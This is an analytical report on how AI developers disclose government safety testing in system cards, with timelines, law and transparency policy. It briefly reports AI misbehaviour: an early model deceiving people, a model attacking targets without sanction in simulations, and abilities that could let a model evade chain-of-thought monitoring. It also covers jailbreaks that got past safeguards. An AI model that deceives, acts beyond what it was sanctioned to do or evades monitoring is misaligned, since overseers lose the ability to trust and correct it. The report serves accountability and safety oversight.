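Anthropic went a little further in *System Card: Claude Opus 4 & Claude Sonnet 4* (May 2025), listing the subjects the two institutes had examined (weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously) but giving no results. The card also includes advice from Apollo Research, a private tester, against releasing an early version of Opus 4 because it deceived people too readily. Anthropic published that embarrassing finding, so it may have left out the institutes' results because the institutes wanted them kept private, though the card gives no reason.

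The table compares these two cards with eight others, including Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Date | Model | Tester | Wording or content | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | AISI and CAISI | "not included in this report" | Bare mention |
| April 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No government body named | Unnamed outside testers | No mention |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | AISI and CAISI | Three areas of catastrophic risk | Subjects |
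| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | AISI | Seven universal jailbreaks, all patched | Results and response |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | AISI | One jailbreak still "being patched" | Results and response |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | CAISI | Cyber, biological and chemical abilities, and safeguards | Subjects |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | AISI | "unable to verify" the final safeguards | Results and response |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | CAISI | "a marginal increase in capabilities" | Results |
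| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | AISI | "compressed testing window" | Results, in AISI's words |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | AISI | "worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks" | Results and response |
| August 2026 | Updated GPT-5.6 | No government body named | "our third-party partners" | No mention |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | AISI | "makes no claims about the overall monitorability" | Results |

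OpenAI wrote seven of the ten cards, so the table reflects its practice more than the industry's. Over two years, its cards went from only mentioning government testing to reporting detailed results, most clearly for AISI's tests. Cards that mention both AISI and CAISI give CAISI's work less space, and none of the ten gives a figure from a CAISI test. That could reflect CAISI's own rules as much as the companies' preferences, since part of its work concerns national security.

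The card for the August update of GPT-5.6 does not mention the universal jailbreaks that AISI had reported in July, and its list of contents has no entry for outside testing by governments or private organisations. OpenAI gave the updated models to ChatGPT users, including those on free accounts, and kept the safeguards it had built for the July versions. The August card refers readers to the July card for details of those safeguards. OpenAI had some reason to be brief, because it measured the updated models' hacking abilities as similar to those of their predecessors.

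### What CAISI and AISI each found in GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5's system card is unusually useful for comparing the two institutes because it covers each in its own section. OpenAI says both received a version of the model representative of the planned release and another that refused fewer requests.

CAISI worked with other parts of the US government to test whether the model could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. Its testing "did not indicate a broad increase" in this ability compared with a version of GPT-5 that had not been trained to refuse. This result is hard to interpret. GPT-5 was eight months old by then, and OpenAI had already applied its stricter biological safeguards to it as a precaution, so a model could show no broad increase over GPT-5 and still be dangerous. The word "broad" also leaves room for an increase in one narrow area, and the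 card does not indicate whether CAISI found one.

The card reports CAISI's hacking results in a similar style. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on a set of capture-the-flag exercises and on a test of finding software flaws. CAISI's experts also questioned the model themselves and saw a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI model for programming. When the launch version refused a request, they used the version with fewer refusals. The card gives no scores for the two tests, so readers cannot tell how large GPT-5.5's lead was.

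AISI's section on hacking does include scores. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% (±12.9 percentage points) of AISI's expert-level tasks at least once in five attempts, compared with 71.4% (±19.8) for GPT-5.4. These figures would fit a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. A difference of four tasks suggests progress, but is too small to be sure that the newer model was much better. AISI cautioned that GPT-5.5's lead over all the models it had tested was within the margin of error.

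GPT-5.5 also completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in 1 of 10 attempts. OpenAI printed AISI's caveats about the simulation next to the result. CAISI's sections contain no comparable list of limitations.

AISI's other section covers the safeguards, including the universal jailbreak and the failed attempt to check the final version. OpenAI says only that it made several updates in response, but that is enough to put the section at the highest level. The card has no section on safeguard testing by CAISI, and it does not show whether CAISI skipped that testing or OpenAI omitted the results.

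OpenAI did not state whether either institute had approved these passages. It was also less exact about the government tests than about one private test. It reported that SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two early versions of the model from 2 to 9 April, and that the released model differed slightly from both. SecureBio therefore finished two weeks before the launch, which left OpenAI some time to respond. The sections on AISI and CAISI give no dates, so readers cannot tell how long OpenAI had to respond to either institute's findings.

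### GPT-6 Astra: findings without a reply

The GPT-6 Astra card also includes AISI's results on monitorability, which is how easily people or other AI systems can detect a model's bad behaviour. Developers often monitor a model by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This works less well if the model can solve hard problems without writing out its reasoning, or can control what it writes there.

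AISI found that, without any written reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on competition mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol had the same success rate on problems that take 3.6 minutes. Astra also followed instructions about the form or content of its reasoning 93% of the time, compared with 48% for Sol. AISI concluded that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but AISI had not tested whether Astra could do so successfully.

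The limits of AISI's testing are prominent in this section. AISI had little time and had not finished testing Astra as an agent, and some of the mathematics problems might have been in Astra's training data. The openness about these limits suggests that AISI wrote or checked the passage, although OpenAI did not confirm this.

The card gives less detail about how OpenAI responded to the findings. In discussing monitorability, the company cited AISI's mathematics result as a sign of roughly a tenfold increase, and said it had no plans to offer customers a version of Astra that answers without reasoning. That comes close to a response, but OpenAI did not say that AISI had prompted it. The company also promised not to accept further losses of monitorability beyond an unspecified limit unless it had new ways to show that its models were well behaved.

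AISI also found a problem that was easier to act on. OpenAI's system gives outside users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the reasoning itself, and up to 80% of these summaries were missing in AISI's long simulated hacking tasks. AISI warned that if the problem continued after launch, it could undermine AISI's plans for monitoring cyber tests. OpenAI published the warning but did not say whether it had found the cause or fixed the problem.

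More detail on one subject can also make an omission elsewhere easy to miss. The cards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have sections on AISI's attacks on the models' cyber safeguards, but Astra's card does not. Instead, OpenAI reported that four private organisations had found no jailbreak serious enough to meet its criteria. AISI had broken the safeguards of both earlier models within hours, so its result for Astra would have been especially informative. Readers cannot tell whether AISI attacked Astra's safeguards before the launch.

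### Where the findings appear

Few people read a system card in full, so more readers see a finding if it is near the front. OpenAI opens its cards with a summary or introduction, and those for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra don't mention a government tester in that opening section.

The contrast is sharpest in the GPT-5.6 system card. OpenAI began the card with the six most important things to know. One is that safeguard testing was more intensive than for any earlier release, and that human experts and "external testers" had looked for gaps. The list omits AISI's universal jailbreaks, which appear much later in the very long card, so people who read only the opening wouldn't learn that testers had succeeded in finding gaps.

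Most readers therefore learn at most what a card discloses. Disclosure is still useful, because journalists and researchers do read the later sections and can report on them. OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to its cards. On 9 September, six days after Astra's launch, it added warnings to the card's alignment section that good results in its own tests did not prove the model reliable elsewhere. The log makes such corrections easy to find, but a customer who read the card on launch day would not have seen them.

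### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card, Google's term for a system card. It published a six-page card on 16 April and a fuller one on 28 April. The fuller card mentioned outside testers but did not name them, so readers could not tell whether any government had tested the model.

Google explained that the first release was experimental and that it had already done its own safety testing. It planned to publish full documentation when the model became generally available. But people could use the experimental version from the first day, and within a week it was free to anyone with a Google account. The card came weeks after the public got access, too late to help people who had already started using the model decide whether to do so.

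The delay became a political issue because Google had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Google and the other developers that signed promised, among other things, to explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing a model's risks. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its commitments. Google said it was honouring them.

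Google gave *Time* magazine, which reported on the letter, details that the card had left out. It said that AISI, Apollo Research and two security companies, Dreadnode and Vaultis, had tested the model, and that it had given AISI the model only after the release on 25 March.

That date shows that AISI's findings cannot have affected Google's decision to release the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because AISI did not yet have the model. The findings could still have affected the version that Google made generally available in June. Without the date, readers would naturally have assumed that AISI tested the model before Google first released it.

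Google disclosed more by November 2025, when its announcement of Gemini 3 named AISI among the bodies with early access. But this is even less informative than a mention of testing, because readers can't tell what AISI did with the model. Elon Musk's company xAI, like Google, published late. It released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and the model card about six weeks later.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A three-week delay like Google's would now be hard to defend if the law covered the model.

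The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". The law does not require the company to name the evaluators or to report separately what each one found. A sentence like the one in o1's card would mostly meet the third-party requirement, although "extent" seems to require more than a yes or no. On a strict reading, a company that used no outside evaluators would have to say so, and readers could no longer assume that it had used them and forgotten to mention it.

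The law might indirectly require a company to disclose a government finding. It requires the company to summarize the results of assessments made under its own published safety framework. The company could hardly leave out a government's test result if its framework counts the test as part of the assessment, but it has a better case for doing so if it treats the test as separate advice. Companies write their own frameworks, so they have considerable control over how government tests are classified.

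Companies may also redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if they describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. But the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that received a bad result from a government test would risk such a penalty if it reported a good one, and would probably be safer not mentioning the result.

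The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for more outside testing, but most of the evidence goes to regulators. The code is a voluntary way for companies to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, developers of the most capable models have independent outsiders evaluate them, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. The developer then sends a report on the model to the AI Office, which supervises such models for the European Commission. The report includes any available reports by the outside evaluators, as long as this respects confidentiality and leaves the evaluators in control of publishing their findings.

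The public gets much less, because signatories publish a summary of the report only where that is necessary to assess or reduce serious risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The summary has to describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level but need not include a government tester's findings, so European regulators may read a full AISI report that users there never see. The code also doesn't guarantee that any government tests the model before release, since a developer can use a private company as its evaluator.

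| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding on the developers it covers | Voluntary, as a way to comply with the AI Act |
| Outside testing | Developers disclose how far they used it | Required, with exceptions |
| Who sees the results | The public, in summary | The AI Office in full, the public in summary if necessary |
| Must the public see a government's findings? | No, unless they form part of the developer's own assessment | No |

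As written, neither set of rules requires most of the government test results that OpenAI includes in its recent system cards. A company could go back to merely mentioning such tests without clearly breaking the rules.

### Whether a bare mention is better than silence

Critics worry that when a system card says only that a government tested the model, the company gains some of the benefit of government approval without having earned it. Someone who reads that AISI tested a model may assume that the model passed. AISI does not pass or fail models, but a customer comparing two products is unlikely to know that.

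The objection is strongest when a company writes "AISI tested this model" whatever the testers found. Readers then learn nothing about the model's safety from the sentence and have no reason to be reassured by it. If the company mentions tests only when they go well, the sentence is some evidence of good results, but readers of its other system cards don't learn about the bad ones. Readers need to know which practice a company follows to interpret the sentence, and companies rarely explain this.

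There is less evidence than this argument might suggest that companies deliberately present government testing as an endorsement. A company that wanted to do so would mention the government at the front, but OpenAI's recent system cards mention it only further in, and several of those mentions are unflattering. The risk that readers will mistake testing for endorsement is greater in launch announcements, which more people read and which have less room for caveats.

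The case for a bare mention is that it gives outsiders something to ask about. A journalist who knows that AISI tested a model can ask when AISI got access and what it found, and a member of a parliamentary committee can ask a minister the same questions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the public had no named tester to ask about, and five months passed between the release and Google's confirmation that AISI had received the model late. A mention also creates a public record that the tester can contradict, so a company that leaves it out is protected from both the questions and the contradiction.

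Requiring full results could also backfire. Testing is voluntary in Britain and the United States, so a company that expected every finding to appear in its system card might give testers less access or none. Some findings would also help attackers if companies published them before fixing the flaws.

On balance, a bare mention of government testing is slightly better than silence, and the harm it can do is easy to prevent. A company could add the dates of the test, the version tested and whether the tester had finished, and could state that the tester had not approved the release. None of that would reveal a jailbreak or a trade secret. If Google had included the test dates in its April card, readers would have known that AISI's test came after the release.

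## Government reports published after release

AISI and CAISI also publish their own reports, usually after the model is released. The developer may still have received the findings before launch. For example, AISI finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra four days before OpenAI released it in November 2026, but published the results two weeks after launch.

When a test is late, even the developer lacks its findings at launch, as happened with the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Testers can still report a late test quickly. AISI disclosed its July incident on 4 August 2026, a week after the last run and eight weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported the disclosure the same day.

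### The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. The two institutes published joint test results 28 days later, on 19 November. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, they had tested the model for a limited period and given Anthropic their findings before its release.

CAISI and AISI ran separate tests of the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and of its safeguards. They compared it with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, o1-preview and GPT-4o. The upgraded model was somewhat better than the others at several tasks. It solved 13 of the 40 public hacking challenges CAISI used, one fewer than the best of the other models.

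CAISI published its biology results, but AISI chose not to. On multiple-choice questions about research tasks, the model did about as well as the other models but mostly far worse than human experts. When CAISI gave it bioinformatics software, its scores rose and sometimes exceeded the experts'.

The safeguard results were the most awkward for Anthropic. CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, and most of them worked. AISI added some of its own and routinely got past the safeguards. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model, and the institutes published their account of them four weeks after the release.

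The institutes added that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a developer may have other measures against misuse. They called all their findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources. There seems to be no public record of Anthropic fixing anything because of these findings. On the scale of evidence, the case therefore reaches only the level where the developer received a finding before release.

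### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024. It mentioned the institutes' tests in the system card but gave no results. The institutes published the results on 18 December. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers hacking, biology and software development but not safeguards. The institutes compared o1 with o1-preview, GPT-4o and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

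| Test | Tester | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | CAISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| "Apprentice" hacking challenges | AISI | 36% | 29% | 46% (36% in the summary) | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model | CAISI | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

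In the machine-learning test, 0% means the model made no improvement and 100% means it matched the best human improvement. The other figures are success rates.

The institutes concluded that o1 performed largely the same as the older models, except in cryptography, where it solved three challenges that none of the others could. In biology it did about as well as the best of them, and its scores rose when CAISI gave it specialist software, as Sonnet's had.

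According to the full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the two institutes were then called, they first ran the model on a small set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults that might be lowering its performance, and adjusted their prompts and software. They then ran all the tests, fixed what remaining faults they could, and ran everything again. CAISI gave each model ten attempts at each of the 40 hacking challenges. o1 solved 45% of the challenges at least once, but only 35% of its individual attempts succeeded, compared with 30% for the best of the other models. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of the attempts.

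The institutes tested an early version of o1 that often made mistakes when using software tools or formatting its answers. They worked around these faults but warned that a better version might score higher. They also spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person, so a user willing to spend more might get better results. The tested version lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI planned for the public one. For these and other reasons, the institutes told readers not to treat the results as a sign that o1 was "safe or appropriate for release".

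The two versions of the report give different results for o1 on AISI's apprentice-level hacking test. In the technical report, o1 ties with the best older model at 46%, but in NIST's summary it scores 36%, clearly below that model. The lower figure is probably a mistake. It matches the upgraded Sonnet's score from a month earlier, and elsewhere the summary calls o1 "the upgraded model", so someone may have reused the November text without updating the number. NIST updated the page in February 2025 but did not fix the discrepancy.

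### How long the public waited

The table shows the number of days between a model's release and the government report on it. The 2024 reports were joint, while the 2026 reports are by AISI alone.

| Model | Release | Report | Delay | When AISI tested it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days | Before release |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days | Before release |
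| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026, to partners only | By 20 April | 13 days at most | Before release, by AISI's account |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | As above | 13 May 2026 | 36 days | After release |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | 28 to 30 April | 5 to 7 days | Before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 (July incident) | 9 June 2026, to partners only | 4 August 2026 | 56 days | After release |
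| GPT-5.6 Sol (July incident) | 9 July 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 26 days | After release |
| Claude Mythos 5 (replays of the incident) | As above | 23 October 2026 | 136 days | After release |
| GPT-6 Astra (simulated attacks) | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days | Before release |
| GPT-6 Astra (Zero Energy range) | As above | 1 December 2026 | 89 days | Probably after release |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (Zero Energy range) | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 days | Before release |

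Two of the report dates are approximate. In AISI's list of publications, the report on Mythos Preview comes before a post dated 20 April, and the report on GPT-5.5 comes after one dated 28 April. Willison (2026) linked to the GPT-5.5 report on 30 April.

In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI later described its April work on Mythos Preview as "pre-deployment testing". The phrase supports the report that AISI had early access but doesn't quite confirm it. Anthropic had given the model only to partners, so AISI could have meant testing before a general release that had not happened.

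The evidence for when AISI tested GPT-6 Astra on the Zero Energy range is indirect. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) dates the institute's work on harder ranges to after the April report on Mythos Preview. Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, so it is unlikely to have been ready before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The 89-day delay was therefore probably due mostly to late testing, whereas the delay for GPT-6.2 Astra was entirely in the reporting.

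The delay between release and report has not steadily shortened. A long delay matters less to the public if the developer has already disclosed the main result. OpenAI published AISI's hacking scores in GPT-5.5's system card on release day, and it did the same with the rate at which GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations. For o1, the public had no government results until the institutes published theirs.

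Unlike tests done before launch, tests done after release can cover versions of a model that the developer made later. In AISI's second report on Mythos Preview, a newer version did better than the one AISI had tested in April, and AISI pointed out that a model's abilities can jump without a new release.

### Five models under colour names

On 20 May 2024, just before the AI summit in Seoul, AISI published its first technical results. It had tested five leading, publicly available language models, which it identified only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow.

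AISI asked the models more than 600 chemistry and biology questions that experts had written for the test. People with doctorates or relevant experience answered some of the same questions, and could search the web and spend up to an hour on each. Most of the models did about as well as these human experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often, and Green was slightly weaker.

The models were much less capable as hackers and programmers. The best solved more than half of 83 hacking challenges meant for high-school students but struggled with 12 meant for university students. AISI also wrote ten challenges itself, so that no model could have seen the answers in training, and got similar results. Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of software tasks that would take an expert less than an hour, and Green completed less than 10%. Neither Purple nor Blue finished any of the longer tasks,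 which could take an expert up to 20 hours.

The safeguard results would have mattered most to a buyer. Green answered up to 28% of one set of harmful questions when AISI asked them without a jailbreak. With a basic jailbreak and five attempts per question, AISI got harmful answers to almost every question from all four models whose results it published. The jailbreaks didn't make answers to harmless questions on similar subjects noticeably less accurate, so the harmful answers may have been accurate too.

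A company choosing a chatbot that month would have wanted to avoid Green, the model that was weakest at software tasks and most willing to help with harmful requests, but it could not find out which product Green was. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* noted that the models' names and versions were not known, and reported a BBC editor's guess that GPT-4o was not among them. The guess was almost certainly right, since AISI had done its tests in April and OpenAI released GPT-4o in May, but it ruled out only one product.

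AISI did not explain why it withheld the names. It may have wanted to keep the companies' goodwill, but that reason is weaker here than it would be for a confidential test before launch, because AISI attacked the models through channels open to any customer. The names also would not have helped attackers much, since every model failed.

Buyers could still learn from the anonymous results that none of these models' safeguards could be relied on. AISI also sent each developer detailed findings about its own model so that the developer could improve it, but the public could not check whether any developer did. The table of delays leaves out these results because the models' release dates cannot be identified without their names.

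### Whether the delays are justified

NIST gave no reason for either delay in 2024. The most obvious explanation is short access, because testers who have a model for only a few weeks before launch lose testing time if they stop to write a report. According to the technical report on o1, the institutes gave OpenAI their "initial findings" before release, which suggests that they finished some of the analysis afterwards.

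Checking takes time too, and a mistake in a government report could unfairly damage a company or reassure its customers. If the o1 summary does contain a wrong figure, 13 days were not quite enough. The need for checking justifies delaying the full report, but it doesn't justify publishing nothing at launch. In June 2026, AISI published an interim summary at launch in Claude Fable 5's system card. The institutes could have done the same with their initial findings on o1.

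A company may also want to check a report for trade secrets before publication. The institutes have reason to agree, because they test with companies' permission. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, criticised this dependence in May 2024, as Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* reported. There is no public account of how long such reviews take or whether they have delayed any of the reports in the table. This reason for delay is the hardest for outsiders to assess, because a company would ask for more time whether it wanted to protect a secret or to keep bad news from coming out until after its launch publicity.

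Publishing a jailbreak that still works would help attackers, so it makes sense to wait until the developer has blocked it. In most other cases, it makes more sense to leave out the dangerous details than to delay the rest of the report. AISI withheld its biology results for both models in 2024, but the institutes still published everything else. They also disagreed about how much was too dangerous to publish, since CAISI included its biology results in the same reports.

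Late publication, however, leaves people who choose or use a model in its first weeks without the government's findings. This loss has grown because companies now replace their models so quickly. In 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, GPT-5.6 77 days later, GPT-6 Astra 56 days after that and GPT-6.2 Astra after another 75. A 28-day delay, like the one for the upgraded Sonnet, would last between a third and a half of the time that each of the first three was OpenAI's newest model. When AISI published GPT-6 Astra's results on the Zero Energy range, OpenAI had already released the next version.

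Waiting two weeks for a full report seems reasonable if the main findings come out at launch. A four-week delay is harder to defend for the finding that publicly available jailbreaks bypassed the upgraded Sonnet's safeguards. The jailbreaks were already online, so attackers would have learned little from confirmation that they worked, and customers who knew sooner could have added their own protections.

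### What a late report can still do

A government report published after release could lead a developer to correct its system card, but there seems to be no public example. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's card several times in September 2026. It added warnings about its alignment tests, removed a chart that had caused confusion, and corrected health scores that a faulty setup had distorted. It did not attribute any of these changes to a government report. On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, a comparison that the card does not include. The next entry in OpenAI's change log, a day later, concerns an agent product called dots.

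A government report can correct the public record even if the model's card stays the same. In GPT-5.5's card, OpenAI reported that the model had completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, in 1 of 10 attempts. In its May report, AISI put the figure at 3 of 10, the same as for the first version of Mythos Preview. The difference could easily be due to luck, or to a change in the model or the test. But anyone who read only the card would have thought GPT-5.5 was further behind Mythos Preview than AISI's later figures suggest.

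Reports published after a model's release can still warn defenders. In its April report on Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control who has access to their systems, configure them securely and keep thorough logs. It directed them to Cyber Essentials, a government scheme for protection against common attacks. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview to its partners, so defenders had at least a few days' notice before the public could use a model about as good at hacking, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was released on 23 April.

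The December warning was less timely, because GPT-6 Astra had already been on sale for almost three months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience after AISI's report on the two Astra models, as Constantin reported. The delay was less dangerous because the public version had safeguards that AISI had switched off for the test. It is unknown how many organisations acted on either warning.

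Of the effects that publishing a government report might have, prompting a developer to fix its model is the one with the least evidence behind it. There is no clear public case of a company repairing a model because a government report embarrassed it. A late test can lead to a fix, as CAISI's did with the two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, but CAISI reported those flaws privately, and the public learned of them only after the repair. That was the right order, since publishing first would have told attackers how to take over customers' sessions. A published report would be needed only if a developer ignored a private one.

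A report published after a model's release is most useful as a baseline for later models. The AI Security Institute (AISI) described its anonymous tests of May 2024 as such a baseline. The upgraded Sonnet, new in November 2024, was a comparison model for o1 a month later. AISI's December 2026 report starts from Mythos Preview's April result to show how far models had advanced in under eight months.

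AISI also uses such results to estimate how fast models are improving at hacking. It measures the length of each task by how long human experts take, or estimate they would take, to complete it. It then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI says it tracks this to help governments prepare.

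A baseline is useful only while the test stays the same and remains hard enough. AISI still limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to keep its results comparable, although this understates what new models can do. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks every time, so those tasks can no longer measure how much better its successors are. In November 2024, AISI tested all four of the models it later compared with o1, and none solved more than 36% of the apprentice-level hacking challenges. In December, o1 and the best of those four each solved 46%. Either AISI had changed the test or the scoring, or one model did much better by chance the second time. Comparing o1's score with the upgraded Sonnet's 36% from November would therefore suggest an advance that the December comparison did not support.

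## Findings the public does not see

AISI and CAISI keep most of their results private. By May 2026 CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST, but it had published only about five reports that named the models. In June the Trump administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August the White House finished a framework for testing new models and kept it secret.

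### Tests done and tests published

CAISI's named reports up to May 2026 were the two joint reports of 2024 and three reports on Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* covers several DeepSeek models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* covers a model from Moonshot AI. The third put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. A sixth report, on GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was online by mid-July.

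According to Raconteur, by early 2026 AISI had published detailed reports on only two named models, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while its figures covered 22 unnamed models.

| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Tests it has disclosed as a total | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | 22 unnamed models by early 2026 |
| Named reports by then | About five | Two |
| Named reports by December 2026 | At least six | At least nine |
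| Named reports on American models | Two, both from 2024 | All nine |

The two totals measure different things, since CAISI may have evaluated one model several times and one report can cover several models. The number of reports may also be slightly too low, because NIST lists another joint exercise with AISI. But these details don't explain such a wide gap. Company documents show that CAISI also tested Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Adding those brings the identifiable tests to about ten, which leaves around 30 that outsiders cannot easily match to any model.

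All of CAISI's named reports since 2024 concern Chinese models. One reason may be that anyone can download a model like Kimi K2 Thinking, so CAISI didn't need permission from its developer, Moonshot, to test it and had no confidentiality agreement to respect. Another may be political, since a report that Chinese models lag behind suits an agency that also promotes American industry. As a result, an American company choosing between an American model and a Chinese one can find a government report only on the Chinese model.

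AISI has become much more open. It has published nine reports, seven of them in 2026, covering at least eight models. But it has still published nothing on some models it is known to have tested. Google confirmed that AISI had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, but there seems to be no public record of what AISI found.

### Totals that outsiders cannot check

Raconteur reported that people had made 1.8 million attempts to break the 22 models' safeguards or get them to perform illicit tasks, and that AISI had identified more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Most of the attempts probably came from a public competition to attack AI agents, whose data AISI has used, rather than from AISI's own pre-release tests. If so, 22 is only a rough guide to how many models AISI had tested itself.

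About 3.4% of the attempts succeeded, an average of about 2,800 per model. Outsiders can't tell how the successes were distributed among the models. One weak model might account for half of them, which would matter to its customers. They also can't tell how many separate flaws the 62,000 successes represent, because a single jailbreak that thousands of people copied would count thousands of times.

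AISI says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. This statement is more useful because one exception would disprove it, but only AISI and the developers know which systems it tested, so outsiders cannot look for an exception.

A count of vulnerabilities found and fixed is evidence that testers were active, but it doesn't show that any product became safer. It leaves out details such as the product affected and the change made, which Anthropic and OpenAI gave for some flaws in 2025.

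### The halt to CAISI's reports

Several people told the *Wall Street Journal* that the administration had directed CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models. Hsiao (2026) relayed the story in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* on 10 June, two days before the government barred foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5.

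The halt may not have been complete at first. If CAISI published its report on GLM-5.2 after the instruction, the instruction apparently allowed reports on Chinese models. But ABC News reported that by August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

Since June the public has learned of CAISI's results mainly from the companies whose models it tests. For example, Anthropic gave a one-sentence account of CAISI's verdict on Fable 5, and CAISI has published nothing to confirm or qualify it. A company has little reason to quote an unfavourable verdict. If CAISI had found a serious weakness in another model that summer, the public would have heard about it only if the developer chose to mention it.

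### The secret framework

Around the end of July, the administration finished the voluntary framework required by the executive order of 2 June. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that officials would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August, officials went over it with invited companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia (Axios, *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026), but companies that were not invited learned nothing about it.

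Most of what is known about the framework's contents comes from people whom officials had briefed. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit, collects their accounts. The framework reportedly covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open-source models. During a review of up to 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log all access to it and restrict its own employees' use of it.

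Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, Britain's AISI could lose early access to American models, and the public could learn less about them, because AISI is now the only one of the two institutes that publishes named results on them. AISI still had early access in November, when it tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release. If officials tightened the rules, outsiders might notice only when AISI's reports stopped.

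### The lawsuit for its release

On 7 August Protect Democracy asked four government bodies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It also asked which companies were participating and what legal authority the government was using. It sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). About a week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right urged the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026).

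By mid-September the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had produced 132 pages with nearly all the text redacted. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little in them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

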